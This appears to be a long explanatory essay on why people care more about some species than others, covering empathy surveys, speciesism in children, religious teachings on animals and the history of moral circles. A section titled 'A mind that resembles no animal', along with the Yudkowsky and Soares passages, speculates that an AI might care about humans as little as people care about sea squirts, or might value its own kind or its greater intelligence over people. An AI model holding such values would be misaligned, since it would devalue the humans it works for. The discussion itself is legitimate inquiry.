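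Three species stood out because their two scores did not match. The tick scored about as well as other invertebrates on empathy, but its compassion score was far below the plateau, which suggests active dislike. The oak scored as low as other plants on empathy but much higher than them on compassion. Miralles and colleagues mention its size, long life, upright shape and symbolic importance as possible reasons. The great white shark also had a high compassion score for an animal so distantly related to humans. Ticks and sharks can both harm people, so danger alone cannot explain why people would let the tick die.

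### Resemblance instead of kinship

People cannot see divergence time in a photograph, so Miralles and colleagues propose that they respond to visible features they recognise as similar to their own, such as a face or limbs. Close relatives of humans have more of these features, which makes divergence time a rough measure of resemblance. However, some animals look less like humans than their divergence time would suggest. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, is more closely related to humans than to trout, but people see it as much more like a trout.

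Some of the lowest-scoring animals support this explanation. Sea squirts are more closely related to humans than beetles or cuttlefish are, but they look like small bags attached to a rock, and their empathy scores were about as low as those of plants and fungi. If people sensed kinship itself, sea squirts should have scored higher. Bivalves, such as scallops, and echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, also scored about this low. None of these animals has an obvious head or front end.

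The resemblance explanation also fits Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, in which observers respond more strongly to those who resemble them. However, Miralles and colleagues compared existing species and did not alter the animals' features one at a time, the way Glocker's team did with babies' faces. An orangutan differs from a scallop in so many ways that the comparison cannot be used to tell which differences affect people's responses.

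Another limitation is that all the participants analysed were European, and the researchers say the test needs repeating in societies that live by hunting or herding. The University of Western Australia's *Animals may feel like us, but the way we think is different* (2025) describes a broader survey of 1,025 children and 190 adults in 15 countries. Children in every country believed that animals have feelings but were reluctant to credit them with human-like thoughts. This suggests that some beliefs about animal minds are widespread, but the survey did not test whether concern falls with distance in the same way everywhere.

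### The gradient in children and autistic adults

Dollion, Miralles and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of phylogenetic proximity on children's empathy towards other species*, put the empathy question to 308 French children aged five to twelve, using 35 of the original species, all vertebrates except two sea squirts. The children's choices also favoured closer relatives of humans, but less strongly than adults' did, and the gradient was steeper in older children. Having animals at home made no difference to the gradient. Resemblance alone should not make the gradient steeper with age, since a frog looks no less human to an adult than to a child.

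Dollion and colleagues suggest that as children grow up, they have more success reading humans and similar animals than reading fish. Or they may specialise in human signals and lose some sensitivity to others, much as babies in their first year get better at recognising human faces and worse at telling other primates' faces apart. Both explanations give experience a role, which the perception-action model can accommodate. But younger children may also have answered more erratically, and random answers would flatten the gradient even if these children felt the same as adults.

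Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022), in *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, gave the original empathy test to 202 adults who reported a professional diagnosis of autism. These participants ranked other species in almost the same order as the comparison group, 1,134 people who had answered the question in 2018. But humans scored only 0.53 in the autistic group, about the same as amphibians and reptiles, compared with 0.87 in the comparison group. When shown a human and another mammal, most autistic participants felt they understood the other mammal better.

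This does not show that autistic people care less about humans, because nobody asked them whom they would save. The researchers point out that people hide and fake their emotions, and that autistic people may have learned from experience how easily they can misread others. A person can also tell you that you have misunderstood, but an animal usually cannot, so some of people's confidence in understanding animals may survive only because nothing contradicts it. The comparison group also rated humans slightly below orangutans, so close resemblance does not guarantee that people feel they understand.

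### Size, beauty, familiarity, mind and fear

Size may help explain how people respond to the oak and the shark. Miralles and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred larger vertebrates. But Dollion and colleagues mention research in which children were more attracted to small and medium-sized dogs than to very small or very large ones.

The effect of beauty is harder to separate from that of resemblance to humans. Nobody rated how attractive the 52 species were, and people may find an animal beautiful partly because it has a face they can read. The oak at least suggests that people can want to save a living thing without thinking they understand its feelings. Such preferences have practical effects, since Miralles and colleagues note that both conservation and scientific research favour the species groups that people like.

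Familiarity has a clearer effect, though mostly on feelings for the familiar species. Gómez-Leal, Costa and colleagues (2021) surveyed 471 adults in *Relationship between emotional intelligence and empathy towards humans and animals* and found that pet owners scored higher than non-owners on empathy for animals but not on empathy for humans. People who already felt for animals may have been more likely to get a pet, so the survey cannot show that living with one increases empathy.

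In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do* (2020), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked children and adults whether they would save people or animals. Children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured humans over dogs less than other children did, by about 0.74 standard deviations. The evidence was mixed on whether familiarity with one species can extend concern to another. In the first of two studies, these children also favoured humans over pigs less, by 0.47 standard deviations, but this difference did not appear in the second, smaller study.

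People's empathy for an animal also depends on the mind they attribute to it. *The Effects of Stereotypes About Animals' Competence and Warmth on Empathy Choice* reports two studies, with 173 and 202 participants. Participants chose whether to take an empathic or an objective view of animals from 16 species. They chose empathy more often for animals with a reputation for competence and, in the second study, also for those with a reputation for warmth. In the first study by Wilks and colleagues, people who saw a wider gap in intelligence between humans and animals favoured humans more. The gap they saw in the capacity for pain and fear did not reliably predict their choices, even though suffering requires that capacity and not intelligence.

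Fear could reduce concern for an animal, but the evidence is thin. *Beyond the home*, a study of people's willingness to rescue stray animals, suggests that worry about catching a disease may suppress empathy. This is an inference from research on the amygdala, a brain region important in fear. Worry about disease might help explain the reaction to ticks, which carry diseases. Sharks are frightening in a different way, and people looking at a photograph of one are in no danger from it.

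### People against koalas

People may feel less for an animal when its interests conflict with theirs than when they consider it alone. The psychologist Daryl Cameron and his team tested part of this idea in *Empathic choices for animals versus humans* (2022). In the first of three studies, participants had to choose between sharing the experience of a human and that of an animal, which was a koala according to Lucchesi's *The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* (2022). They preferred to share the human's experience and rated sharing the animal's as more mentally demanding.

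In the other two studies, participants considered humans and koalas separately, choosing each time whether to share the individual's feelings or remain objective. They avoided sharing humans' feelings but not koalas'. They also rated empathy for humans as more demanding, according to the John Templeton Foundation. Empathy for the animal was therefore weaker only when it competed directly with empathy for a person.

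The koala may be an unusually favourable case. In the later studies with 16 species, participants preferred to stay objective about every group of animals, even though no human was competing for their empathy. Cameron and colleagues measured whether people were willing to share feelings, which is different from being willing to help.

Even so, the result may apply to political decisions. In Penn State's *Are people more willing to empathize with animals or with other humans?*, Cameron says that people who think they must choose between using a piece of land and conserving it for animals may be more likely to side with humans. A charity appeal usually presents no such choice. Lucchesi describes an American television advertisement for a charity that showed wounded cats and miserable dogs. It made many viewers reach for the remote control, but it helped the charity raise $30 million within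 a year.

### Favouring humans because they are human

Competition does not explain why people so often choose the human. They may do so because humans have greater mental abilities, or because of speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments that separated these two explanations. Most adults chose to save a human over a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities and an equal capacity to feel. The tendency persisted even when the chimpanzee was more intelligent than the human.

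Children favour humans over animals less strongly than adults do. Wilks and colleagues asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. When the choice was between one person and one dog, 35 per cent of the children saved the person, 28 per cent saved the dog and the others could not decide. Among adults, 85 per cent saved the person and 8 per cent the dog. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults saved the person. Both groups chose to save pigs less often than dogs, but 18 per cent of the children chose a pig over a person, compared with 3 per cent of the adults.

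To check whether the children were simply reporting which animals they liked, the researchers asked in a second study what a man who always does the right thing would do. The results were similar. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so the two age groups seem to have disagreed about what the differences between the species justify.

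Caviola and colleagues then tested whether children care less about species or less about intelligence. They told participants in the United States and Spain a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever. All of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants chose whom to save. In the table, -1 means everyone saved the person, 1 means everyone saved the monkey, and answers of "cannot decide" count as 0.

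| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | -0.77 | 0.12 | -0.71 | -0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | -0.62 | -0.14 | -0.60 | -0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally less clever monkey | -0.58 | 0.03 | -0.56 | -0.22 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | -0.16 | 0.05 | -0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | -0.20 | 0.41 | -0.09 | 0.45 |

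Adults clearly favoured the person over the monkey when the two were equally clever, so intelligence cannot be their only reason. It was one reason, though, because their preference nearly disappeared when the monkey was much cleverer. Children favoured the person less than adults did in almost every comparison, which supports the view that children are less speciesist. However, when the Spanish participants had to choose between one person and five monkeys, the difference between children and adults was not statistically significant. Participants may also have assumed differences that the story did not rule out, such as the person living longer, and a child may see a talking monkey as a storybook character.

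None of these choices had real consequences, and the answers depend on the setting. In the photograph test by Miralles and colleagues, no species had a compassion score above 0.79, so people chose to save the human in at most 79 per cent of pairings, even though the alternatives included plants and a fungus. That is a weaker preference than American adults showed for a person over a single pig. Volunteers for an online test about biodiversity may have been unusually fond of wildlife.

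Wilks and colleagues believe adults' strong preference for humans is probably an ideology that people absorb from society. They found no increase in the preference between the ages of five and nine, which suggests that it develops later, perhaps when young people learn more about how society uses animals. Late development is weak evidence of learning, though, since puberty also comes late and isn't learned. Comparing societies would be a better test, and the researchers predict a weaker preference where more people are vegetarian.

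### How eating animals changes what people see in them

People's use of an animal can also affect what they believe about its mind. In research cited by Wilks and colleagues, the psychologists Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and their colleagues found that people credit animals with less mind when they expect to eat them. Expecting to eat an animal does not change its mental abilities, so this effect suggests that eating animals influences how people judge their minds, and not only that people choose to eat animals they already consider stupid. People who dislike harming animals but enjoy meat can reduce the conflict by deciding that the animal has less of a mind to harm.

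People's ratings of dogs and pigs fit this explanation. Wilks and colleagues compared the two because they are similar in size, behaviour and intelligence, but people treat pigs as food. Both adults and children rated dogs as more intelligent and more able to feel than pigs. However, most people know dogs better than pigs, which could also explain the ratings.

Children may have less need than adults to justify using animals. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which children were less likely than adults to class farm animals as food. Wilks and colleagues add that many young children in cities know little about how meat is produced and mostly meet animals as friendly characters in stories. If this partly explains why children favour humans less than adults do, adults' lower regard for animals is partly a result of using them. Usefulness can also improve an animal's position. In Lucchesi's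 example, a family treats the Labrador that goes on a duck hunt as a valued member and eats the duck.

### A mind that resembles no animal

Machines and humans have no common ancestor, so we cannot use divergence time to predict how a machine would regard people. If any part of the human pattern carried over, it would have to be the response to resemblance, and the result would depend on what the machine compared people with. One possible rule is to care most about whatever is most like oneself, and another is to care most about humans and then about whatever is most like them. A person following either rule makes much the same choices, so the photograph tests cannot distinguish the two. A machine following the first rule might care as little about humans as we do about sea squirts, whereas one following the second would care about humans most. A machine that had learned from people's judgements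 might well acquire the second rule, along with human biases against other animals.

It is also unclear which beings a machine would treat as similar to itself. A language model has no face or limbs, but it uses human language. The review *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* proposes that people care more easily about species whose signals they recognise, because those species are easier to model. If the same were true of a machine trained on human text, people might be among the easiest beings for it to care about. But the proposal applies to observers who already have some tendency to care, and being able to model people accurately would not give a machine that tendency.

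An artificial mind would share the other human biases only under further conditions. Speciesism would disadvantage people if the machine treated other machines as its own kind. Valuing intelligence, as adults do, would also disadvantage people if the machine was more intelligent than any human. Denying that food animals have minds seems to depend on discomfort about harming them. A machine without that discomfort would have no reason to underestimate human minds, but it would also lack the feeling that leads some people to give up meat.

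## What religious traditions teach about animals

Some people give up meat because animal suffering troubles them, and others because their religion requires it. A religious rule can protect animals that few people would choose to save when shown photographs, because people can follow the rule without finding the animal appealing or understanding its feelings. Jains, for instance, try not to harm insects.

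### Non-harm and rebirth in India

Jains, Buddhists and many Hindus share the ideal of *ahimsa*, which means not harming living beings. One reason for it is the belief that people can be reborn as animals and animals as people, so an animal may once have been a relative. In an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha teaches that it is hard to find a being who has never been one's mother. Rebirth also gives people a selfish reason to be kind, because the harm they do affects their own future lives. The *Laws of Manu*, an ancient Hindu code, warns that whoever eats an animal in this world will be eaten by it in the next.

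Jains apply the ideal of non-violence most strictly. They believe that plants and even microscopic organisms have souls, and that committing violence binds a person's soul more tightly to the cycle of rebirth. Many will not eat onions or other root vegetables, because pulling up the root destroys the whole plant. *Religion and food* (Pew Research Center, 2021) reports that 67 per cent of Indian Jains surveyed said they avoided root vegetables, and 92 per cent called themselves vegetarian. Among all Indian adults, 39 per cent called themselves vegetarian, though 81 per cent limited meat in some way.

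| Religion in India | Vegetarian | Would never eat in the home of someone whose religion has different food rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jains | 92% | 72% |
| Hindus | 44% | 51% |
| Buddhists | 25% | 37% |
| Christians | 10% | 28% |
| Muslims | 8% | 33% |

The second column suggests that concern for animals is only part of the explanation, since refusing vegetarian food from a neighbour who eats meat does not save any animal. In the caste system, meat is traditionally impure, and a person can become impure by sharing food with those who eat it. People who share a doctrine can also eat very differently. Pew Research Center found that 53 per cent of Hindus outside the lower castes were vegetarian, compared with 40 per cent of lower-caste Hindus. The regional difference was even larger, with 71 per cent vegetarian in the north and 18 per cent in the east. Belief also seems to matter, since 46 per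 cent of Hindus who considered religion very important were vegetarian, compared with 33 per cent of other Hindus.

The doctrines also have exceptions. Hindu texts often praise vegetarianism, as Pew Research Center notes, but ancient Hindu priests sacrificed animals, and the *Laws of Manu* excuses this on the ground that killing for sacrifice is not really killing. Buddhists undertake not to kill, but the early monastic rules allowed monks to accept meat unless they had reason to think someone had killed the animal for them.

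### Ashoka's edicts

The emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC, made non-harm state policy. He had recently conquered Kalinga, on the east coast, in a war that by his own count killed 100,000 people, and remorse over it strengthened his commitment to Buddhism. He had his reforms carved on rocks and pillars. In these inscriptions, translated by Dhammika in *The Edicts of King Asoka*, he claims to have provided medical treatment for animals as well as people, and to have planted trees and dug wells along the roads for both. His cooks, who had once killed hundreds of thousands of animals a day for curry, now killed only two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and he promised that they would eventually spare these too.

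Twenty-six years after his coronation, Ashoka protected a long list of species, including parrots, bats, tortoises, porcupines and squirrels. He also protected goats, ewes and sows that were pregnant or giving milk, and their young up to six months old. He forbade people to feed one animal to another or to burn husks with living creatures inside, and he banned castrating livestock on certain holy days. But he protected other four-footed animals only if they were "neither useful nor edible", so an adult sheep with no lamb could still be slaughtered.

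Historians disagree about how far the policy went. In Dhammika's translation, the first edict bans slaughter and sacrifice throughout Ashoka's domain. The translation in Fordham University's *The Rock Edicts, c. 257 BCE* limits the ban to sacrifices in the capital. The narrower reading seems more likely, because Ashoka later protected nursing sows, which he would hardly have needed to do if all slaughter were already illegal. According to a Greek inscription found in Afghanistan, hunting and fishing had stopped in his realm. Bollee, in *History of Vegetarianism and Cow Veneration in India*, advises against taking literally either this claim or the number given for animals killed in the palace kitchens.

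Ashoka believed that persuasion had achieved more than regulation, but Dhammika points out that nobody knows how effective the reforms were or how long they lasted. Ashoka's motives were mixed. He wrote of repaying a debt to all beings by making them happy, but he also repeatedly promised that good conduct would earn merit in the next world.

### Mercy and slaughter in Judaism and Islam

Jewish law forbids causing animals needless pain, a rule called *tza'ar ba'alei chayim*, "the suffering of living creatures". The rabbis of the Talmud derived the rule, which the Torah does not state outright, from the biblical duty to help unload an animal struggling under its burden. Other commandments give working animals a day of rest on the Sabbath and forbid farmers to muzzle an ox while it threshes grain.

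Leviticus forbids killing an animal and its young on the same day. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides thought the rule was meant to spare the mother the pain of seeing her young killed. In Sefaria's text of the *Guide of the Perplexed*, he argues that this pain is very great and no different from a human mother's, because a mother's love comes from the imagination, which most animals have, and not from reason.

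The Jewish rule against causing animals suffering still leaves people free to use them. Priests sacrificed animals in the Temple in Jerusalem until the Romans destroyed it in AD 70, and the *Shulchan Aruch*, a standard code of Jewish law, exempts anything necessary for medicine or other human purposes. To produce kosher meat, a slaughterer must cut the animal's throat swiftly with an extremely sharp knife. Many rabbis hold that this is meant to reduce pain, though experts disagree about how it compares with modern methods. In 2000 a committee of the Conservative movement, one of the main branches of American Judaism, applied the rule to ban hoisting conscious animals by a chain before slaughter.

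According to one Talmudic story, people should pity animals even when slaughtering them is lawful. A frightened calf on its way to slaughter hid its head in the robes of Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi, who told it to go, because it had been created for this. He then suffered years of illness, which he saw as a punishment for his lack of pity.

Islamic teachings about mercy to animals also assume that people will eat meat. In the Quran, animals form communities like those of humans and praise God in their own way. According to well-known reports of Muhammad's teaching, God punished a woman who locked up a cat until it starved and forgave a sinner who gave water to a thirsty dog. Islamic law prohibits making animals fight for entertainment and allows killing them only for food or to prevent harm. The slaughterer invokes God's name over each animal and cuts its throat, and Muhammad told his followers to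 sharpen the blade so that the animal would suffer less.

Islamic duties toward animals are compatible with killing them on a very large scale. At Eid al-Adha, Muslims sacrifice animals to commemorate Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son. Many jurists permit a vegetarian diet but do not consider it better than eating meat. Some Muslims disagree, arguing from the same sources that humans are God's stewards on earth and that the Quran requires compassion.

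### Christianity from Aquinas to *Laudato si'*

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, thought that people owed nothing to animals themselves. In a chapter of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, translated in *Of God and His Creatures*, he argued that a being with an intellect governs its own acts, whereas an animal acts as its nature drives it. He compared whatever cannot govern its own acts to a tool, which a craftsman looks after for the sake of the work he does with it. He concluded that God provides for rational creatures for their own sakes and for all others so that rational creatures can use them, and that killing an animal therefore does it no injustice.

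Aquinas still had to explain why the Bible forbids some kinds of cruelty, such as killing a mother bird with her young. His main answer was that a man who is cruel to animals may go on to be cruel to people. He added that harming an animal may cost somebody money. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, one that concerns an animal but is owed to someone else. In this explanation the mother bird's pain does not matter in itself, whereas Maimonides would have counted it. If a man could torment animals all his life without becoming harsher towards people, Aquinas's main objection would not apply to him.

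The Archdiocese of Washington's *On Kindness to Animals and Why It Is an Important Virtue* still uses a passage from Aquinas to support the idea that being kind to animals makes people more humane. Wade's *Animal theology and ethical concerns* (2004) traces Aquinas's influence to the present day and describes how the Anglican theologian Andrew Linzey rejects the idea that animals exist as instruments.

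*Aquinas' Inconsistency on the Nature and the Treatment of Animals* argues that Aquinas's view conflicts with his own principles. He ranked animals above plants and plants above lifeless objects, and he believed that a being's rank should affect how people treat it, so he should have concluded that animals deserve better treatment than mere things. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Cruelty to Animals* (1908) offers a way to repair the theory. It holds that animals have no rights, but that God gave them a nature that can suffer, so hurting them for no reasonable purpose violates his order and is sinful whatever it does to the offender's character. On this account, tormenting animals in private is also wrong, though the duty not to do it is still owed to God rather than to the animals.

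Aquinas thought humans may use animals because animals lack reason. He believed that angels have far greater intellects than humans, yet he held that no rational creature exists for another's profit. A more capable artificial mind that accepted this principle would have no licence to treat people as tools, unless it decided that human reasoning did not count as reason.

Christian clergy later helped turn kindness to animals into an organised cause. On 16 June 1824 the Reverend Arthur Broome brought reformers together in a London coffee house to found the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, later the RSPCA. An earlier society, started in Liverpool in 1809, had not lasted. Three clergymen, including Broome, joined a committee to publish tracts and sermons, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. A second committee was to inspect markets and slaughterhouses. One of the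 society's first inspectors secured 63 convictions, mostly for offences at Smithfield meat market. Broome gave up his parish for the work and went to prison for the society's debts.

One of the founders, Lewis Gompertz, was Jewish. He kept the society going after Broome's imprisonment. He refused to eat meat, and he would not ride in a coach because of what the horses suffered. In 1832 the society declared that its work rested entirely on Christian principles, and Gompertz resigned soon afterwards because he believed the change excluded him.

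The Catholic position has since moved closer to valuing animals for themselves. In *Laudato si'* (2015), a letter to the whole Church on the environment, Pope Francis rejected the idea that dominion over the earth justifies absolute power over other creatures, and wrote that these creatures have value of their own in God's eyes. He also kept Aquinas's argument, warning that people who mistreat animals will soon mistreat one another.

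### Did universal concern depend on one religion?

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even human concern for other humans owes a lot to Christianity. They write that Christian universalism played an undeniable part in ending most slavery. Christians believed that God had made all human beings and that all were equal in his eyes. This belief also motivated missionaries, which helped the religion spread. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people could have invented universalism without first going through a religious stage like this, but they conclude that moral progress was more fragile than that.

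The founding of the SPCA offers some support for this. The RSPCA's *Our history* lists William Wilberforce, the evangelical campaigner against the slave trade, among those present at the founding meeting. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who later led the fight in Parliament to abolish slavery, chaired it. But Christian belief alone was not enough. Christians owned slaves for many centuries, and Aquinas illustrated his argument about animals by remarking that slaves exist for the use of the free.

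Whether Christianity was necessary is harder to test, because we cannot rerun history without it. Ashoka's edicts are the best evidence that universal concern did not require it. More than two centuries before Jesus was born, Ashoka wrote that "all men are my children", promised to work for the welfare of people beyond his borders and extended non-harm to all beings. But he did not abolish slavery, so his example does not rule out the narrower claim that abolition needed Christianity.

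Greece was another source. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, the Greek philosophers Pythagoras and Empedocles, who also believed in rebirth, taught that killing animals was a crime. But the religions did not all develop their ideas independently. Jains, Buddhists and Hindus were in constant contact with one another, Christians and Muslims built on Jewish teaching, and scholars have long debated whether Greek ideas about rebirth came from the East. There may be only two or three independent cases.

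Even two religious traditions that taught universal concern would make it look less like an accident of history, since people reached it from different beliefs about God and the soul. But they don't make it less dependent on human psychology, because many of the teachings work by extending family feeling. Buddhists learn that an animal may once have been their mother, Ashoka called his subjects his children, and Christians call one another brothers and sisters under one Father. Ashoka's edicts and the Torah both give special protection to mothers with young. Herders also had a practical reason to spare nursing animals, but Maimonides explained the Torah's rule by appealing to a mother's love. A mind without any attachment to kin would have little reason to care that an animal may once have been its mother.

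The promise of merit or punishment relies less on human feelings. Any agent that cared about its own future would have a reason to be kind if it believed that cruelty would be repaid in another life, but its kindness might end if it stopped believing this.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there must be other ways to come to care about every sentient being. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think such concern is much less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI. The history of religion cannot confirm or refute these guesses, because all its examples come from humans.

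## How the range of beings people care about has widened and narrowed

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests matter to that person for their own sake. Societies have moral circles too, which their laws and customs partly reveal. Many writers believe that moral circles have widened over the centuries, and some think that reasoning widened them. If reasoning did widen them, concern for outsiders depends less on historical accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

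### Singer's argument from impartial reasons

In *History of European Morals* (1869), the historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that benevolent feeling at first includes only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. Two years later, Charles Darwin called kindness to animals one of the latest moral acquisitions. In a passage that Miralles and colleagues quote, he suggested that it "seems to arise incidentally" as human sympathies become more tender and spread further.

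In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gave a reason why the widening should continue. He starts from biology. Before human ancestors could argue about ethics, natural selection had made them care about relatives and about partners who returned their help.

Suppose one of these ancestors, a hunter, wants the best part of a kill. His companions can talk, and they ask why he should have it. "Because I want it" will not persuade them, since they all want it too. He needs a reason they could accept, such as that the best part should go to whoever made the kill. But under that rule somebody else will get the best part next week. By offering this reason, he has accepted that his own interests do not count for more just because they are his.

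Someone who sees that "because I want it" is an arbitrary reason to his companions may then notice that his tribe is one among many, and that "because they are our people" will sound just as arbitrary to the next tribe. Singer applies the same test to species. A stranger's interests matter because the stranger's life can go well or badly, and so can the life of any animal that can suffer. He concludes, in a passage the blogger jlmasterson quotes in *What success looks like for animals*, that the circle of concern can justifiably stop growing only when it includes everyone "whose welfare can be affected by our actions". Species can still be treated differently, since a pig has no interest in voting, but a pig's pain should count as much as similar pain in a person.

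The argument assumes that the hunter already cares about somebody and that he needs to justify himself to others, and reasoning supplies neither. Consistency can only extend concern that already exists, and a tyrant strong enough to take the meat can say "because I want it" without contradicting himself. The argument is weaker still for animals, because a pig cannot demand a justification and the hunter's companions may all be happy with a rule that favours humans. Only a wish to be consistent would then lead him to include animals, and people can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency.

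### Measuring a moral circle

In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2016) introduced a scale that measures how wide people's circles are. People place each of 30 beings and things in one of four zones. An entry scores 3 points in the inner circle, which is for those whose welfare the person feels obliged to protect, 2 in the outer circle, 1 in the fringes and 0 outside, so totals run from 0 to 90. The entries form ten groups of three, and each group can score up to 9. The table gives the averages for the first sample, 117 Americans.

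| Group | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.90 |
| Members of one's own group | 6.40 |
| Revered people | 5.39 |
| Stigmatised people | 5.35 |
| Members of other groups | 4.52 |
| Animals with a high capacity to feel | 3.85 |
| Natural environments | 3.53 |
| Animals with a low capacity to feel | 2.64 |
| Plants | 2.52 |
| Villains | 1.10 |

The average total was 44.21, but individual totals ranged from 17 to 84. Villains scored below plants, so people must consider more than the capacity to suffer. People who showed more concern for animals with a high capacity to feel also tended to show more for members of other groups (a correlation of 0.36). This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern and can only care more about animals by caring less about humans. They showed no more concern for villains than other people did, which suggests that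 they were not simply giving everything high scores.

People with high scores might not act on the concern they report. In a second study by Crimston and colleagues, people with higher scores said they were more willing to give money to animal and environmental causes, but the money was hypothetical. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* provides better evidence because it covers people who had made large sacrifices for strangers. These people expressed more concern than a comparison group for nearly every kind of person outside their family and friends, and for animals with a high capacity to feel.

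The scale is less reliable for comparing populations. The second study recruited Americans through the same website as the first, but their average score was 54.13, and the ten-point gap between the two studies is much too large to be chance.

Political views are linked to how people distribute concern. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, asked 131 people to divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 categories, from immediate family to everything in existence. More conservative people gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). In a follow-up with about twice as many people and no limit on the units, this correlation fell to 0.14, so politics accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in that share. Conservatives and liberals in the follow-up did not reliably differ in the total they gave, or in the amounts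 for humans and for nonhumans. Some of the difference in the first study may therefore have come from making people divide a fixed total.

Differences between countries also seem small. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) gave the 30-item scale to 6,665 people, most of them young, at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93, and differences between countries accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The true differences could be larger, because students in different countries may be more alike than the general populations are. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports four studies in which Chinese participants ranked people in much the same order as the Americans had, with family and close friends first and murderers last.

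### Animals in the law

These surveys are too recent to show whether circles have widened since Lecky's time. Laws go back further, though they also bind people who feel nothing for animals. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to beat or ill-treat cattle, horses and sheep, punishable by a fine of up to five pounds. In 1835 it added dogs and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals as sentient beings. The Act covers all vertebrates and octopuses, crabs and their relatives, which the government included after a scientific review found strong evidence that they can feel.

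Crimston and colleagues report that Spain took steps in 2008 to give great apes a right to life and freedom from torture, and that New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2012. Singer's argument does not apply to the river, which has no feelings to consider. According to jlmasterson, California banned octopus farming in 2024, in a law that refers to the animals' intelligence.

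Most of these steps required people to give up little. The 1822 act still let farmers kill cattle as long as they did not abuse them, and the 2022 act did not itself ban boiling crabs alive. California banned octopus farming when the industry hardly existed. The company planning the world's first octopus factory farm, in the Canary Islands, still lacks the approvals it needs.

Gómez-Leal and colleagues describe a shift in public opinion over recent decades, from seeing animals as objects for human use towards care and compassion. But people's conduct has moved the other way where concern for animals would mean giving something up. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for meat in 1961 and more than 80 billion in 2022, while the human population grew only about two and a half times. Most of the increase was in chickens, which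 people can now afford to eat far more often.

*The moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that factory farming probably did not shrink the moral circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. That is hard to reconcile with the 1822 act, which protected farm animals before it protected dogs. It seems more accurate to place farm animals near the edge of the circle, since people will punish a drover for beating a cow but won't give up beef.

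### What has dropped out of the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that whether the range of beings people care about has steadily widened depends on which cases one counts. Ancient Greeks consulted gods about affairs of state, gave them food and treasure, and feared to damage their sacred places, whereas modern governments build roads through such places. The dead have also lost standing, since people now often ignore their wishes, forget their names and dig up their graves. Snakes were once sacred in many places but are now seen as ordinary animals. Medieval courts sometimes tried and acquitted rats and insects, which no longer get a legal hearing.

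One answer is that people stopped honouring gods because they stopped believing in them, so their moral standards did not change. Branwen quotes C. S. Lewis, who made a similar point about witches by arguing that a man is not humane for setting no mousetraps if he believes there are no mice in his house. But Branwen objects that historians apply this reasoning selectively, since they call it moral progress when people start caring about a being but say the being never existed when people stop.

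The same test also makes some of the widening look less like moral progress. Britain added crabs to its sentience law because of evidence that they can feel. Legislators who had always thought that suffering matters could vote for that without changing their values. Much of the apparent widening and narrowing of the circle may come from changes in what people believe about which beings exist and what those beings can feel.

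Branwen's objection works well against Lecky, who claimed to describe a historical tendency. It is weaker against Singer, who argued about where the circle ought to stop. He could reply that a nonexistent god has no welfare to affect. The dead are a harder case for him, because they did exist and many people think that breaking a promise to them wrongs them.

Concern can also widen for some beings while it narrows for others. The Nazi government passed a broad animal protection law in 1933, the year it began driving Jews out of public life. Concern for New Zealand's Whanganui River is a return to an older view, because the Māori there regard the river as an ancestor.

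### Safety and threat

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain why concern for others both widens and narrows. They argue that human moral psychology evolved to respond to conditions rather than to be fixedly tribal. In their view, people restrict their concern to their own group when they meet signs of danger from outsiders, such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce food. Where those signs are absent, people can develop an inclusive morality that extends to foreigners and animals. Many biological traits depend on conditions in this way. Some water fleas, for example, grow protective spines only when the water carries chemical traces of a predator.

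On this account, inclusive morality is a sort of luxury that people could lose if conditions got worse. They could lose it even while safe, if a politician convinced them that outsiders were dangerous. The political scientist Christian Welzel, whom Waytz and colleagues quote, thinks that as threats to survival fade, people become more tolerant and feel more solidarity with those outside their own group.

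The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades. Branwen suspects that Americans have stopped feeling threatened, rather than become more merciful, because no traitor could now help an enemy invade. The government did execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had spied on the one weapon that could destroy the country.

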